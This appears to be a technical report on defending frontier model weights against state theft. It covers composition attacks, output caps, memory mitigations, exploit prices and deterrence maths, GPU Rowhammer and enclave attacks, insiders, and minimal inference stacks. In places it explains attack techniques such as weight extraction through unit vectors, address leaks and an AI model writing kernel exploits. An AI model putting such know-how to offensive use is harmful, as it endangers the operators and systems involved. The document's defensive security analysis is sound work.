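Even if every piece of code is signed, an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

A compromised host could extract weights from an accelerator without introducing unsigned code or exploiting a flaw in the signed code. Suppose the accelerator accepts two signed routines, one that multiplies a weight matrix, W, by a vector the host supplies and one that returns a result to the host. Every normal answer uses both, with many other steps in between. But the host could supply a vector with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, so that the product is column j of W, and then request the result immediately. If W has 10,000 columns, 10,000 such requests reveal all of it.

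Ascend-CC counters this by checking the order of operations. When the developer prepares a model, Ascend-CC calculates an authentication code over the compiled routines in the correct order. Before the chip decrypts the weights, it locks the host out of the task queue and recalculates the authentication code from what the host has queued. It stops if anything is missing, added or out of place, so the host in the example could not jump straight from the multiplication to the output.

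This check covers which routines run and in what order, but not which data each routine receives. The design therefore needs both this check and a separate rule in the chip's memory manager that blocks everything except the model's output from being copied to the host.

A fixed sequence suits a finished model that repeats the same steps for every token. Training and research need more freedom, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such checks are feasible there. They also suggest restricting the accelerator to a few large routines verified in combination.

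### A physical cap on outbound data

The draft standard also assumes that some of these defences will fail, so it requires hardware to limit how much data can leave a Weight Enclave. This limit holds even if an attacker controls every program inside. Removing S bytes at r bits per second takes 8S/r seconds, so removing one terabyte at one megabit per second takes about 93 days.

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the size of the cap, because it depends on the model and the attacker. A tighter cap also limits useful work. The next table assumes that only token IDs leave the enclave, at two bytes each.

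| Cap on the whole enclave | Time to remove one terabyte | Most tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's figure for SL5) | 20 months | 0.8 billion |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.4 billion |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 54 billion |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 5.4 trillion |

At one megabit per second, a chatbot with 100 million daily users could give each of them only 54 tokens a day. The draft instead covers a laboratory that uses its models mostly for its own research, where many of the tokens never need to leave the protected system. The developer can remove a model's intermediate reasoning, send out only summaries of results, or have the protected model write a plan that weaker models carry out elsewhere.

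How much an output cap slows a model depends heavily on what counts as output. As published, Ascend-CC returns a score for every possible next token, and the host chooses one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, that is 256 kilobytes per generated token, so a cap of one megabit per second would allow about one token every two seconds. A designer who wanted to combine Ascend-CC with such a cap would have to move the choice of token onto the chip, which would add a little code to the trusted part.

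The bandwidth cap has to apply to the enclave as a whole, because a thousand servers with a one-megabit-per-second link each could leak a terabyte in just over two hours. An attacker can also compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually degrades a model only slightly, and it would cut the time to leak that terabyte over a single such link from 93 days to about 23. The stolen data would share the link with legitimate answers, so an attacker in a hurry would noticeably slow the service.

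The cap, like a rate-limited output guard, can't protect a short decryption key, so the draft also requires the accelerators to keep their keys in dedicated hardware that the host can't read.

The cap makes it hard to train one model at several sites, as some developers now do. Weight Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, and anything too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible, and speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day by carrying drives between them. One of those drives could hold more data than the network link could carry in months, so the people who handle the drives and their keys would need guarding as closely as the link.

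## Whether exploit mitigations cost a state enough to deter it

Some large programs have to handle plaintext weights however an operator partitions a GPU server, and nobody has yet shrunk NVIDIA's driver or PyTorch enough for people to check either one completely. An operator can protect such programs with mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Many mitigations need only a compiler setting or a newer processor, and one change can cover millions of lines of code.

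Mitigations also work against exploits that the defender has never seen. A patch removes one flaw from a state's stockpile, but the state can often substitute another, because flaws that corrupt memory are usually interchangeable. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a mitigation that seems to prevent such substitution. Apple's in-house attack team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones so that they would work on phones with the new protection. The team couldn't restore any of the chains, even by swapping in new flaws. A mitigation that worked this well on servers could make a large part of a state's stockpile useless at once.

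Hardening would still be unlikely to stop every attack. At an illustrative density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, PyTorch's core and NVIDIA's kernel driver would contain about 21. To have a 90 per cent chance of facing none, the operator would need mitigations that block 99.5 per cent of them, and most mitigations do little about logic errors. The case for hardening therefore depends on making exploits so expensive and unreliable that a state may decide the weights aren't worth the trouble.

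### The steps of an exploit, and what blocks each one

Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server (CVE-2026-4747) where the usual mitigations were missing. The server copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96. The excess overwrote the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends, so an attacker could choose what the kernel did next.

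Compilers can guard against this by placing a secret value, called a canary, in front of the return address and checking it before the function returns. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with character arrays, so this function, which used an integer array, had none.

Modern systems also follow W^X, under which memory can be writable or executable but not both, so an attacker can't simply send new code and run it. Attackers usually get round this with return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already in the kernel. They have to know where those fragments are, which is easier on FreeBSD because it doesn't randomise its kernel's location. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model wrote an exploit that gave an outsider without an account full control of a FreeBSD machine.

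**Address randomisation** hides the fragments by loading the program at a different place each time. Linux loads its kernel code at one of about 500 positions, and a wrong guess usually crashes the machine. But the code moves as a block, so one leaked address reveals the rest. In an exploit for Linux, Mythos Preview read the address of the kernel's divide-by-zero handler from a table at a fixed location, one byte at a time, and subtracted the handler's known offset to find where the kernel was loaded.

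**Control-flow integrity** checks that a program jumps only to permitted places. Some processors do part of this by signing code addresses and checking each signature before using the address. A strict version also checks that the function about to be called is of the type the code was written to call. Mythos Preview's Linux exploit ended by making the network scheduler call the function that sets a process's privileges, and a strict check would probably have rejected that call. An attacker can avoid the check by changing only data, such as the record of which user is running a program, and one who wants weights may need only to read memory.

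This mitigation also protects only code compiled to use it. According to Charrier and colleagues, the Samsung image library that attackers exploited through a single flaw had no such checks, and the phone's memory allocator also failed to apply some of its defences. An operator can't recompile NVIDIA's closed libraries to add missing checks.

**Sandboxing** limits what an attacker can reach after taking over a program. Apple says it has blocked Safari's web-page process from directly accessing thousands of other services and all device drivers. An attacker who takes over that process then needs another flaw in something it can still reach. An operator can sandbox a gateway or file decoder in the same way, but the process that drives the GPU must keep its access to the GPU driver.

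### Memory tagging and CHERI

Memory tagging acts earlier, when a program first misuses memory. Under Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), every 16 bytes of memory have one of 16 tags, as does each pointer (a stored memory address). Whenever the program uses a pointer, the processor checks that its tag matches the memory's tag. If the allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags, a write just past the end of a block always fails. The allocator also changes a block's tag when the program frees it, which catches most use-after-free errors.

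A write to a more distant block has about a one-in-16 chance of matching that block's tag. A wrong guess crashes the program, but data-centre software often restarts crashed programs automatically, so an attacker could keep trying and would have an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. Each crash also leaves evidence that the operator can investigate, so the attacker may lose the exploit.

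Apple found the original Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) too weak to stop attackers. In one of its modes, the processor reports a bad memory access only after the program has continued, which leaves time for an attack. Apple therefore always stops the program as soon as a bad access occurs. Apple also groups memory by the type of data it holds and uses tags mainly for small blocks within each group.

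The tags must also stay secret. Researchers have bypassed MTE on Google's Pixel phones by timing operations that the processor began speculatively and then discarded. Apple designed its chips so that tag values can't influence speculative execution. Memory Integrity Enforcement first appeared in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It misses some errors, such as an overflow from one field to another within the same block.

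CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces each pointer with a capability that includes the bounds of the memory it covers and what the program may do there. seL4's kernel checks its capabilities in software when a program makes a request, whereas a CHERI processor checks them on every memory access. A hidden bit marks each capability as valid, and the processor clears that bit if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, so an attacker can't forge one. The checks don't rely on secret tags, so a capability for a 64-byte buffer won't permit a write to the 65th byte however often the attacker tries.

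CHERI prevents use-after-free errors only if the system finds and revokes old capabilities before it reuses their memory. Developers must recompile their software and sometimes change it. CHERI also doesn't correct a program that grants access to the wrong person.

### What GPU servers have

| Mitigation | What it stops | Type of barrier | On the server's CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address randomisation | Finding code and data | Probabilistic; one leak can defeat it | Yes |
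| Control-flow integrity | Redirecting the program | Mostly deterministic; signed addresses depend on a secret key | Partial, and depends on how each program was built |
| Sandboxing | Reaching other programs and data | Deterministic, if the sandbox has no flaw | Yes, but a GPU program keeps access to the driver |
| Memory tagging | Misusing memory | Deterministic for neighbouring blocks, otherwise probabilistic | Not on the Intel and AMD processors in most GPU servers |
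| CHERI | Misusing memory | Deterministic | No; Arm has built a prototype, Morello |

GPU servers therefore mostly lack the two mitigations that are most effective against memory corruption. Even if the CPU had them, they would check only the CPU's own memory accesses. When a GPU reads or writes the host's memory directly, only the IOMMU limits it.

The GPU has fewer of these protections. Its memory controller separates the memory of different programs, but the routines inside one program generally run without canaries, control-flow checks or tags, and they share memory with the weights. NVIDIA publishes little about which mitigations protect its GSP firmware, apart from the modules written in SPARK. Apple's results are good evidence that mitigations can work on a device whose maker controls both the chip and the operating system, but no GPU server has had a comparable test.

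### Tedious barriers and hard ones

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken mitigations that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and many copies can run at once. They expect hard barriers, such as W^X and Linux's address randomisation, to keep their value. One leaked address defeats randomisation, but the attacker usually has to find a second flaw to get that leak, so patience with the first one isn't enough.

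Their results support the distinction fairly well. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them. When it started as an ordinary user on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

One of the exploits described in detail cost under $1,000 and another cost under $2,000. Each took the model less than a day. Both started from flaws already patched in Linux, and both needed a network-administration permission that is unavailable on most hardened machines. Finding a new flaw would add to the cost, but these are very small sums for work that used to take a skilled person days or weeks.

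Linux can check what the kernel copies to ordinary programs and block copies of sensitive objects, such as the record of a process's privileges. To get past this mitigation in one of the exploits, Mythos Preview identified the kinds of memory the check didn't cover and read everything it needed from those, including an address left on its own kernel stack.

Researchers also bypassed Apple's memory tagging sooner than its five years of development might suggest. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, with Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April, with help from Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit changed only data, so checks on control flow wouldn't have caught it.

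The attack started from an existing account on the machine, so a remote attacker would have needed at least one more flaw. Calif also says that human experts still mattered, because the model found it harder to get past a new mitigation than to find familiar types of flaw. The mitigation made the attack harder, but a small team with a good model overcame it in a week, which is very little effort for a state.

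### Where attackers went in 2025

If mitigations deterred capable attackers, one might expect the number of zero-days in use to fall. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021.

The choice of targets did change. Browsers, which have some of the strongest mitigations, accounted for less than 10 per cent of the 2025 total, well down from 2021 and 2022. Flaws in operating systems rose to 39, from 31 the year before, and those in business products reached a record 43. Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, which may explain part of the decline in browser flaws.

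Phone attacks also suggest that mitigations make exploitation harder. Several exploit chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, partly because attackers had to get past new barriers. But researchers also recovered more complete chains than in earlier years, so they counted flaws they would previously have missed. And the attack on Samsung's image library needed only one flaw.

The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days. Commercial surveillance companies or their customers used 18, state espionage groups used 15, and criminals used the other nine. Most of the surveillance companies sell mainly to states, according to a Google engineer, so a state that can't develop a difficult exploit can often buy one.

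State groups concentrated on firewalls, routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, which often has weaker defences and little monitoring. Hardening seems to have done more to move attacks to easier targets than to reduce the number of attacks. An AI laboratory benefits from this shift only if its own systems include no easy targets.

### What exploits cost

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish the prices they offer. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected such price lists in early 2026. The UAE broker Crowdfense offered the following prices.

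| Exploit | Top offer |
|---|---|
| Take over an iPhone without the user doing anything | $5–7 million |
| Run code on an Apache web server | $500,000 |
| Escape from a VMware or Hyper-V virtual machine | $500,000 |
| Gain full control of Linux from an ordinary account | $100,000 |
| Run code on a Cisco or Fortinet device | $100,000 |

iPhone prices have risen a great deal. In January 2019, Schneier, in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, noted that the broker Zerodium had raised its best iPhone offer from $1.5 million to $2 million. A Russian broker, Operation Zero, has since offered $20 million for phone exploits, and SecurityWeek explains that modern phone defences make it difficult to do much with a single flaw.

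The software under a GPU server shows no such trend. Paganini (2019), in *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*, reports that Zerodium's offer for a VMware escape rose from $80,000 in August 2017 to $500,000 in March 2019. Crowdfense offered the same amount seven years later. Comparing two different brokers is rough, but the offers don't suggest that server mitigations have recently made exploits much more expensive.

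Advertised prices also overstate what sellers get. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) estimates that brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 per cent of the advertised price. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that price depends not only on production cost but also on how badly buyers want the exploit, whether they get it exclusively and what cheaper alternatives they have. A state with its own researchers may therefore be able to develop an exploit for much less than its market price.

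Losing an exploit can cost more than buying one. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a manager who stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million. The employer lost $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component, which is nearly nine times the maximum sale price for all eight.

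### Deterrence as an inequality

An attack is deterred if its expected cost is greater than its expected gain:

c + qE > pV

Here c is the cost of carrying out the operation, E is the cost of replacing the exploits it uses, and q is the chance that the victim discovers them. The attack succeeds with probability p, and the weights are worth V to the state. E is multiplied by q because a state with a stockpile has already paid for its exploits, as RAND argues, and pays again only if it loses them.

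Suppose the attack needs one exploit to run code on a server, another to take control of Linux and a third to escape from a virtual machine. At Crowdfense's prices, the three cost $1.1 million in total. Let c be $10 million, RAND's upper budget for a standard operation by a leading state, and assume in the defender's favour that the state always loses all three exploits, so q is 1. In the next table, the lower value of V is roughly the training cost RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, and the higher value is RAND's upper budget for a top-priority operation.

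| Value of the weights (V) | Chance of success (p) | Exploit cost needed to deter | Multiple of $1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 50% | $90 million | 82 |
| $200 million | 10% | $10 million | 9 |
| $1 billion | 50% | $490 million | 445 |
| $1 billion | 10% | $90 million | 82 |

An 82-fold rise would be very large even for this market, where Operation Zero's $20 million offer is only ten times Zerodium's best iPhone offer of January 2019. If losing each of the three exploits cost $4.4 million, as with the stolen components, the total would be $13 million, about a seventh of the amount needed for deterrence in the first row. If the victim had only a one-in-four chance of discovering the exploits, every figure in the last two columns would be four times higher.

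The table also shows that a defender gains more by making attacks fail than by making exploits expensive. With V at $200 million, cutting the chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent divides the exploit price needed for deterrence by nine. Below 5 per cent, the attack isn't worth its $10 million operating cost even if the exploits are free.

Mitigations can lower p, the attacker's chance of success, especially across several independent layers. Suppose an operator had the eight layers that RAND wants at SL5, each as hard to break as an iPhone, and the attacker had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each one. The exploits would cost $56 million, and the chance of getting through all eight layers would be 17 per cent. If the weights were worth $200 million, the expected gain would be $34 million, less than the total cost of $66 million, so the attack would not be worthwhile. If the weights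 were worth $1 billion, the expected gain would be $168 million, and the attack would be worthwhile.

V, the value of the weights to the state, is the most uncertain number in the calculation. A state that could train an equivalent model itself might value the weights at less than their training cost, since stealing them would save only part of that cost. A state that can't buy enough chips, or that sees a military advantage in the weights, might value them at far more. No plausible exploit price would deter a state that put the value in the tens of billions, unless its chance of success was very small.

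### Whether cost limits how often a state attacks

Defenders of mitigations can reply that cost still limits how often a state uses its exploits and on how many targets, even if it never rules out an attack. Apple says that spyware customers use chains costing millions of dollars against a very small number of people. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) lists exposure and the passage of time among the factors that reduce an exploit's value, which gives its owner a reason to save it for important targets.

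This restraint seems to be weakening. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned its clients about DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits that attackers could use on a large scale. Expensive exploits can also leak to people who never paid for them, as Calif says happened with DarkSword.

AI bug-finding may weaken this deterrent further. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models now search so heavily that someone else will probably find the flaw soon. d'Antoine, who runs a company in the exploit business, argues that the owner must use such an exploit quickly. The state also loses less if the exploit is discovered, because it gives up perhaps six months of remaining use instead of five years. A state must then replace its exploits more often, which makes a stockpile more expensive to maintain, but it has less reason to hold back the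 ones it has.

Rationing exploits mainly protects a state's lowest-priority targets, and a frontier model's weights would probably be near the top of the list. A laboratory benefits much more if the theft requires many separate break-ins. With a rate-limited output guard and a daily restart, stealing a two-terabyte model through one server would take about 1,100 break-ins. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the exploit, the attacker would have a one-in-three chance of finishing undetected. If mitigations made the exploit less reliable, and the resulting crashes raised the risk to 0.5 per cent per break-in, that chance would fall to 0.4 per cent.

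## The case that code size is the wrong target

A state that can't get through the software around a model can attack the chips that run it, steal a password, tamper with an update or recruit an employee. Sceptics therefore argue that an operator could spend years deleting code and proving the rest correct, only for the attacker to switch to one of these routes. They add that proofs guarantee less than their supporters suggest.

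### Memory errors on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by reading it repeatedly. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended them to NVIDIA GPUs. Its attack flipped a few bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and made machine-learning models less accurate, but it could not target particular data.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such flips to take over a whole machine. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record which memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights. The program also gained full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on, because NVIDIA's kernel driver trusted data that the GPU could change. The whole attack takes under 20 seconds on the test card, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics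 card vulnerability*.

Those tests ran with the card's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, switched off. Two cloud providers rented out similar cards with it off, but NVIDIA advises customers to switch it on. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then took control of a host with the card's error correction on. Finding usable errors on the card took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

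The danger to frontier weights is less clear. All three attacks require running the attacker's own code on the GPU, so someone who can only send text to a model would first have to break in. Data-centre GPUs for large models also mostly use a different type of memory, HBM. *GPUThor* found no flips on the one HBM card it tested, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. This is only mildly reassuring, because the paper says a more sophisticated attack might succeed there. NVIDIA's security notice also suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be vulnerable.

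Better code would have stopped part of *GPUBreach*. With the IOMMU on, the attack needed memory-safety errors in NVIDIA's driver to get from the GPU to the host, and a driver written in Rust would probably have crashed instead. The weights would still have leaked, because they leaked from the GPU's own memory. An operator has to keep attackers' code off the GPU to protect them, for example by running only signed routines, as the SL5 Task Force's draft standard requires. A short, fixed list of routines is much easier to sign and check than the output of a compiler that keeps generating new ones.

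### Firmware and attestation keys

An attacker who controls a GPU's firmware may be able to bypass whatever the kernel enforces. *FAARM* (2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs. Because nothing checked the firmware loaded onto the GPU's controller, someone who already controlled the kernel could load an altered version and defeat the enclaves that researchers had designed for these GPUs. *FAARM* proposes checking the firmware's signature before any protected task starts, which takes under 2 milliseconds.

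NVIDIA's GPUs already check firmware signatures, so MOLE would not work on them unchanged. But outsiders know little about the firmware that passes the check. According to the slides for *MOLE* (2025), NVIDIA has released few details of the controllers inside its GPUs, and Gu and colleagues could not establish exactly how one controller starts another.

Processor flaws can also undermine attestation, which an operator needs to release a decryption key only to approved software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone, assuming an attacker who controls the host and can change its stored firmware. They ran their own code on AMD's secure processor, then extracted the root secret behind its signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a valid attestation for any firmware version, so a key-management service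 that trusted such a machine could send the attacker the key for the weights.

These attacks target firmware, which is already part of the trusted code base, so they are not an argument against shrinking it. But the AMD case suggests that small code is not enough. AMD meant to confine the root secret to a boot program that is built into the chip, presumably short, and impossible to change after manufacture. One flaw was in that program, and the other was in the hardware that controls the fuses, which store the chip's permanent settings. AMD does not document publicly how it protects the secret, so outside experts could not review the design, however small it was.

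### Physical attacks on enclaves

The makers of current TEEs traded resistance to physical attack for speed, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Cloud customers therefore have to trust the provider to guard the machines.

Physical attacks have become cheap. In 2025 KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board costing less than 50 euros. An attacker with limited access to a server's motherboard places the board between the processor and the memory, and can then read data that Intel's and AMD's enclaves should protect. The university says an attacker might get this access through maintenance staff or government surveillance, for example. The weakness is in the hardware, so the manufacturers can't easily fix it.

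Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, observed the memory traffic of newer servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system. They extracted a key used to authenticate attestations from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them pass NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running programs without any protection. Intel and AMD say that their trusted execution environments are not meant to stop physical attacks.

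A laboratory can respond by releasing keys only to particular processors that it installed in a building it guards. A key extracted from a processor bought elsewhere would then be useless, so the attacker would have to tamper with one of the laboratory's own machines. Several blockchain projects are adopting similar checks.

If a physical attack breaks an enclave, all the host software that the enclave was shutting out returns to the trusted code base. An operator who has also deleted most of that software therefore loses much less than one who relied on the enclave alone.

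### Passwords, updates and insiders

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Only about eight of the 38 depend directly on software flaws. The others include bribery, wiretaps, break-ins and finding a less secure copy of the weights. The 38 are not equally likely, so the count doesn't measure risk. But RAND concludes from this variety that more investment against one category doesn't make up for gaps in another.

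Shrinking the trusted code base does not protect against stolen credentials. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. At an AI laboratory, an attacker who took over an administrator's laptop could request the weights as that administrator, and even a perfectly verified system would release them.

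Attackers can also get in through updates, because a signature shows who released an update but not what it does. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had added a back door to updates that the American software company SolarWinds then signed and sent to its customers.

Insiders may not need to attack any software. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an OpenAI employee in October. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. Nobody has proved this in court, and a recording of a meeting doesn't contain weights.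 But researchers quoted in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) think the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access.

To see how much these routes matter, suppose a state attacks the software and also tries every other route, and that the two efforts succeed independently with probabilities s and r. Its chance of getting the weights is then 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). The figures below are only illustrations.

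| Success through software (s) | Success through other routes (r) | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

Securing the software cuts the chance of theft by 40 percentage points if the other routes stay open, and by 76 points if the operator has mostly closed them. Guarding staff and buildings while neglecting the software cuts the chance only from 95 to 90.5 per cent. RAND's warning therefore applies just as much to a laboratory that relies entirely on guards and background checks.

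A smaller trusted code base also helps close some of the other attack routes. If one administrator's laptop can release the weights, the laptop's software is part of the trusted code base. The operator can remove it from there by requiring several people to approve each release, which RAND recommends from SL3. With fewer packages, fewer suppliers could send a malicious update. If the remaining code changes only a few times a month, two people can read every change before anyone signs it, which they could not do for a project as busy as Kubernetes.

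### How far RAND's experts disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed on how to stop amateurs and opportunists, but not on how to stop states. Their views ranged from believing that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

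They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a laboratory could not secure the weights without cutting this number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also debated limits on outgoing data heatedly.

Neither extreme view gives much reason to oppose small code in particular. The optimists accept some reduction, since SL3 already calls for less code around the weights, but they have a case against going further, to verified kernels or purpose-built GPU drivers. If the pessimists are right, guards and background checks are as futile as verified kernels against the few top-priority operations, but any of these defences might still stop some of the far more numerous standard operations.

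In 2024 there was overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. Battering RAM and TEE.fail, both published later, make that consensus look too optimistic for any site where a state might get physical access.

### Proofs about AI and proofs about ordinary code

Some of the best-known criticism of formal verification concerns proposals to prove that AI systems are safe. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. There is a gap between each of these and the next, and a proof that a program meets its specification closes only the gap between those two.

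Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, first objects that model weights are far too large to reason about. Even a model with a few billion parameters is well beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact can make a proof easier, but its conclusions then don't apply to the real model.

The second objection is that proving an AI system safe within a mathematical model of the world, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes, also requires showing that the model is accurate, which may be just as hard. Tegmark and Omohundro, for instance, suggested requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't yet understand all the DNA and RNA in the human body, so nobody could write the specification.

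These are strong objections to proofs about how an AI will behave, but protecting weights doesn't require such proofs. A kernel's specification might require that one program can't read another's memory without the right capability. Every term in that requirement refers to something inside the computer, and the code that has to meet it is about 10,000 lines long and written by people. An output guard's specification can be simpler still, because the guard can limit how much data leaves without predicting what the model will write. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours formally verified software but objects to treating it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

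Supporters can oversell proofs about ordinary code too. An operator who calls a GPU server "proved secure" because its kernel is verified ignores the driver, the firmware and the memory chips, and most bugs in verified systems have appeared where verified code meets parts like these. The specification also may not match how the hardware actually behaves, and Rowhammer and the physical attacks on TEEs exploit that mismatch.

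To prove a kernel correct, its developers must state what they assume about the hardware. An operator can use the published assumptions for the seL4 kernel to work out what else to protect, such as the IOMMU's settings, the memory chips and the room that houses the server. Nobody has written a comparable list for Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

### The cost in engineers and research speed

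The sceptics have a stronger argument about staffing. Few engineers can verify a kernel or write a GPU driver, and many of them could instead be securing accounts, looking for intruders or testing defences. RAND generally advises organisations to get the controls at one security level working well before they invest in the next. Verifying a kernel is a poor use of a laboratory's best engineers while its administrators can still copy the weights to a laptop.

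A small code base does save expert time later. If an expert can examine 500 lines a day closely enough to find subtle flaws, 10,000 lines would take 20 working days. SGLang, the PyTorch core and NVIDIA's kernel driver, which total 2.4 million lines, would take one person about 20 years. Ten experts could finish in about two years, but much of the code would have changed by then.

Research speed is harder to protect. RAND warns that shrinking the attack surface at SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than at lower levels, and its experts disagreed most about measures like this. If an experiment takes a day and reviewing its code takes another, a researcher who works on one experiment at a time will finish half as many. A laboratory that accepts such delays could fall behind a less careful competitor, and the competitor's weights would then be the most valuable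 to steal.

The delay matters less for serving finished models, because that code can stay fixed for longer. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models outside the protected area, so that only code for the most valuable weights has to wait for review. RAND suggests that an organisation aiming to reach several security levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early, alongside the basics. Those slow measures would probably include verifying a kernel or replacing a GPU driver.

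## How small a serving or training stack can be

To run a trained language model, software has to load the weights into memory, run a fixed list of matrix operations on them, pick a token from the resulting probabilities, and move requests in and answers out. Most of the rest of today's stack exists to make this fast, to support many models and GPUs, or to let engineers change things easily. An operator who gave up some of that could need far less code, which would take far fewer experts to review or prove correct.

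### Programs that contain only the mathematics

Andrej Karpathy published llama2.c in 2023 to show how little code the mathematics needs. It runs models with Meta's Llama 2 architecture using about 700 lines of C and the standard C library. In the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers, processing each token takes 225 matrix-vector multiplications, seven in each layer and one at the end. Other short functions normalise the numbers, combine information from earlier tokens and pick the next token. At the illustrative density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, 700 lines would have a 99.3 per cent chance of containing none.

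llama2.c runs on an ordinary processor, answers one request at a time and does little to check its model file for errors. It is also slow. Producing a token means reading every weight the token uses, so a server that reads memory at 500 gigabytes a second would need four seconds per token for a two-terabyte model. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If that fraction were a twentieth, the same server could produce five tokens a second. This would be far too slow for a public chatbot, but it might do for a few very sensitive uses, and the server would need no GPU driver or GPU firmware at all.

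Karpathy's llm.c (2024) trains GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, without PyTorch or Python. The version for ordinary processors has about 1,000 lines. The GPU version has about 5,000 and has trained the largest GPT-2, with about 1.6 billion parameters, on eight H100 GPUs in a day. But the GPU version still depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries for matrix multiplication, another NVIDIA library for communication between GPUs, and the usual driver, all of which are harder to remove than PyTorch and Python.

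### Recording the driver's work and replaying it

*GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2022) describes a way to run neural networks on a phone's GPU without its normal software. For Arm's Mali GPUs, that software includes a 48-megabyte user-mode library and a kernel driver with 45,000 lines of code. Much of it exists for graphics, because games keep creating new, unpredictable work. One game demo sent a GPU 32,000 jobs in 50 seconds. A neural network repeats the same short list of jobs on different inputs, and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, needs only 45 jobs.

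GPUReplay therefore runs the full stack once, records what it does to the GPU, and repeats that later:

1. A developer adds recording code, under 1,000 lines for each family of GPUs, to the open-source kernel driver and runs the network once.
2. The recorder logs each access to the GPU's control registers and each interrupt the GPU sends back. It also copies the memory that holds the GPU's commands and compiled routines.
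3. The recorder works out which memory addresses hold the network's input and output.
4. On the target device, a small program called the replayer loads the copied memory and puts a new input at the input address.
5. The replayer repeats the register accesses in order, waits for the same interrupts, and checks that the GPU's responses match the recording wherever a difference would matter.
6. The replayer reads the answer from the output address.

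The replayer takes up about 50 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of Mali's user-mode library, and has a few thousand lines of code. It can run inside a trusted execution environment or without an operating system. The recorder and replayer don't have to interpret most of what they copy, so developers don't have to reverse-engineer the vendor's closed code.

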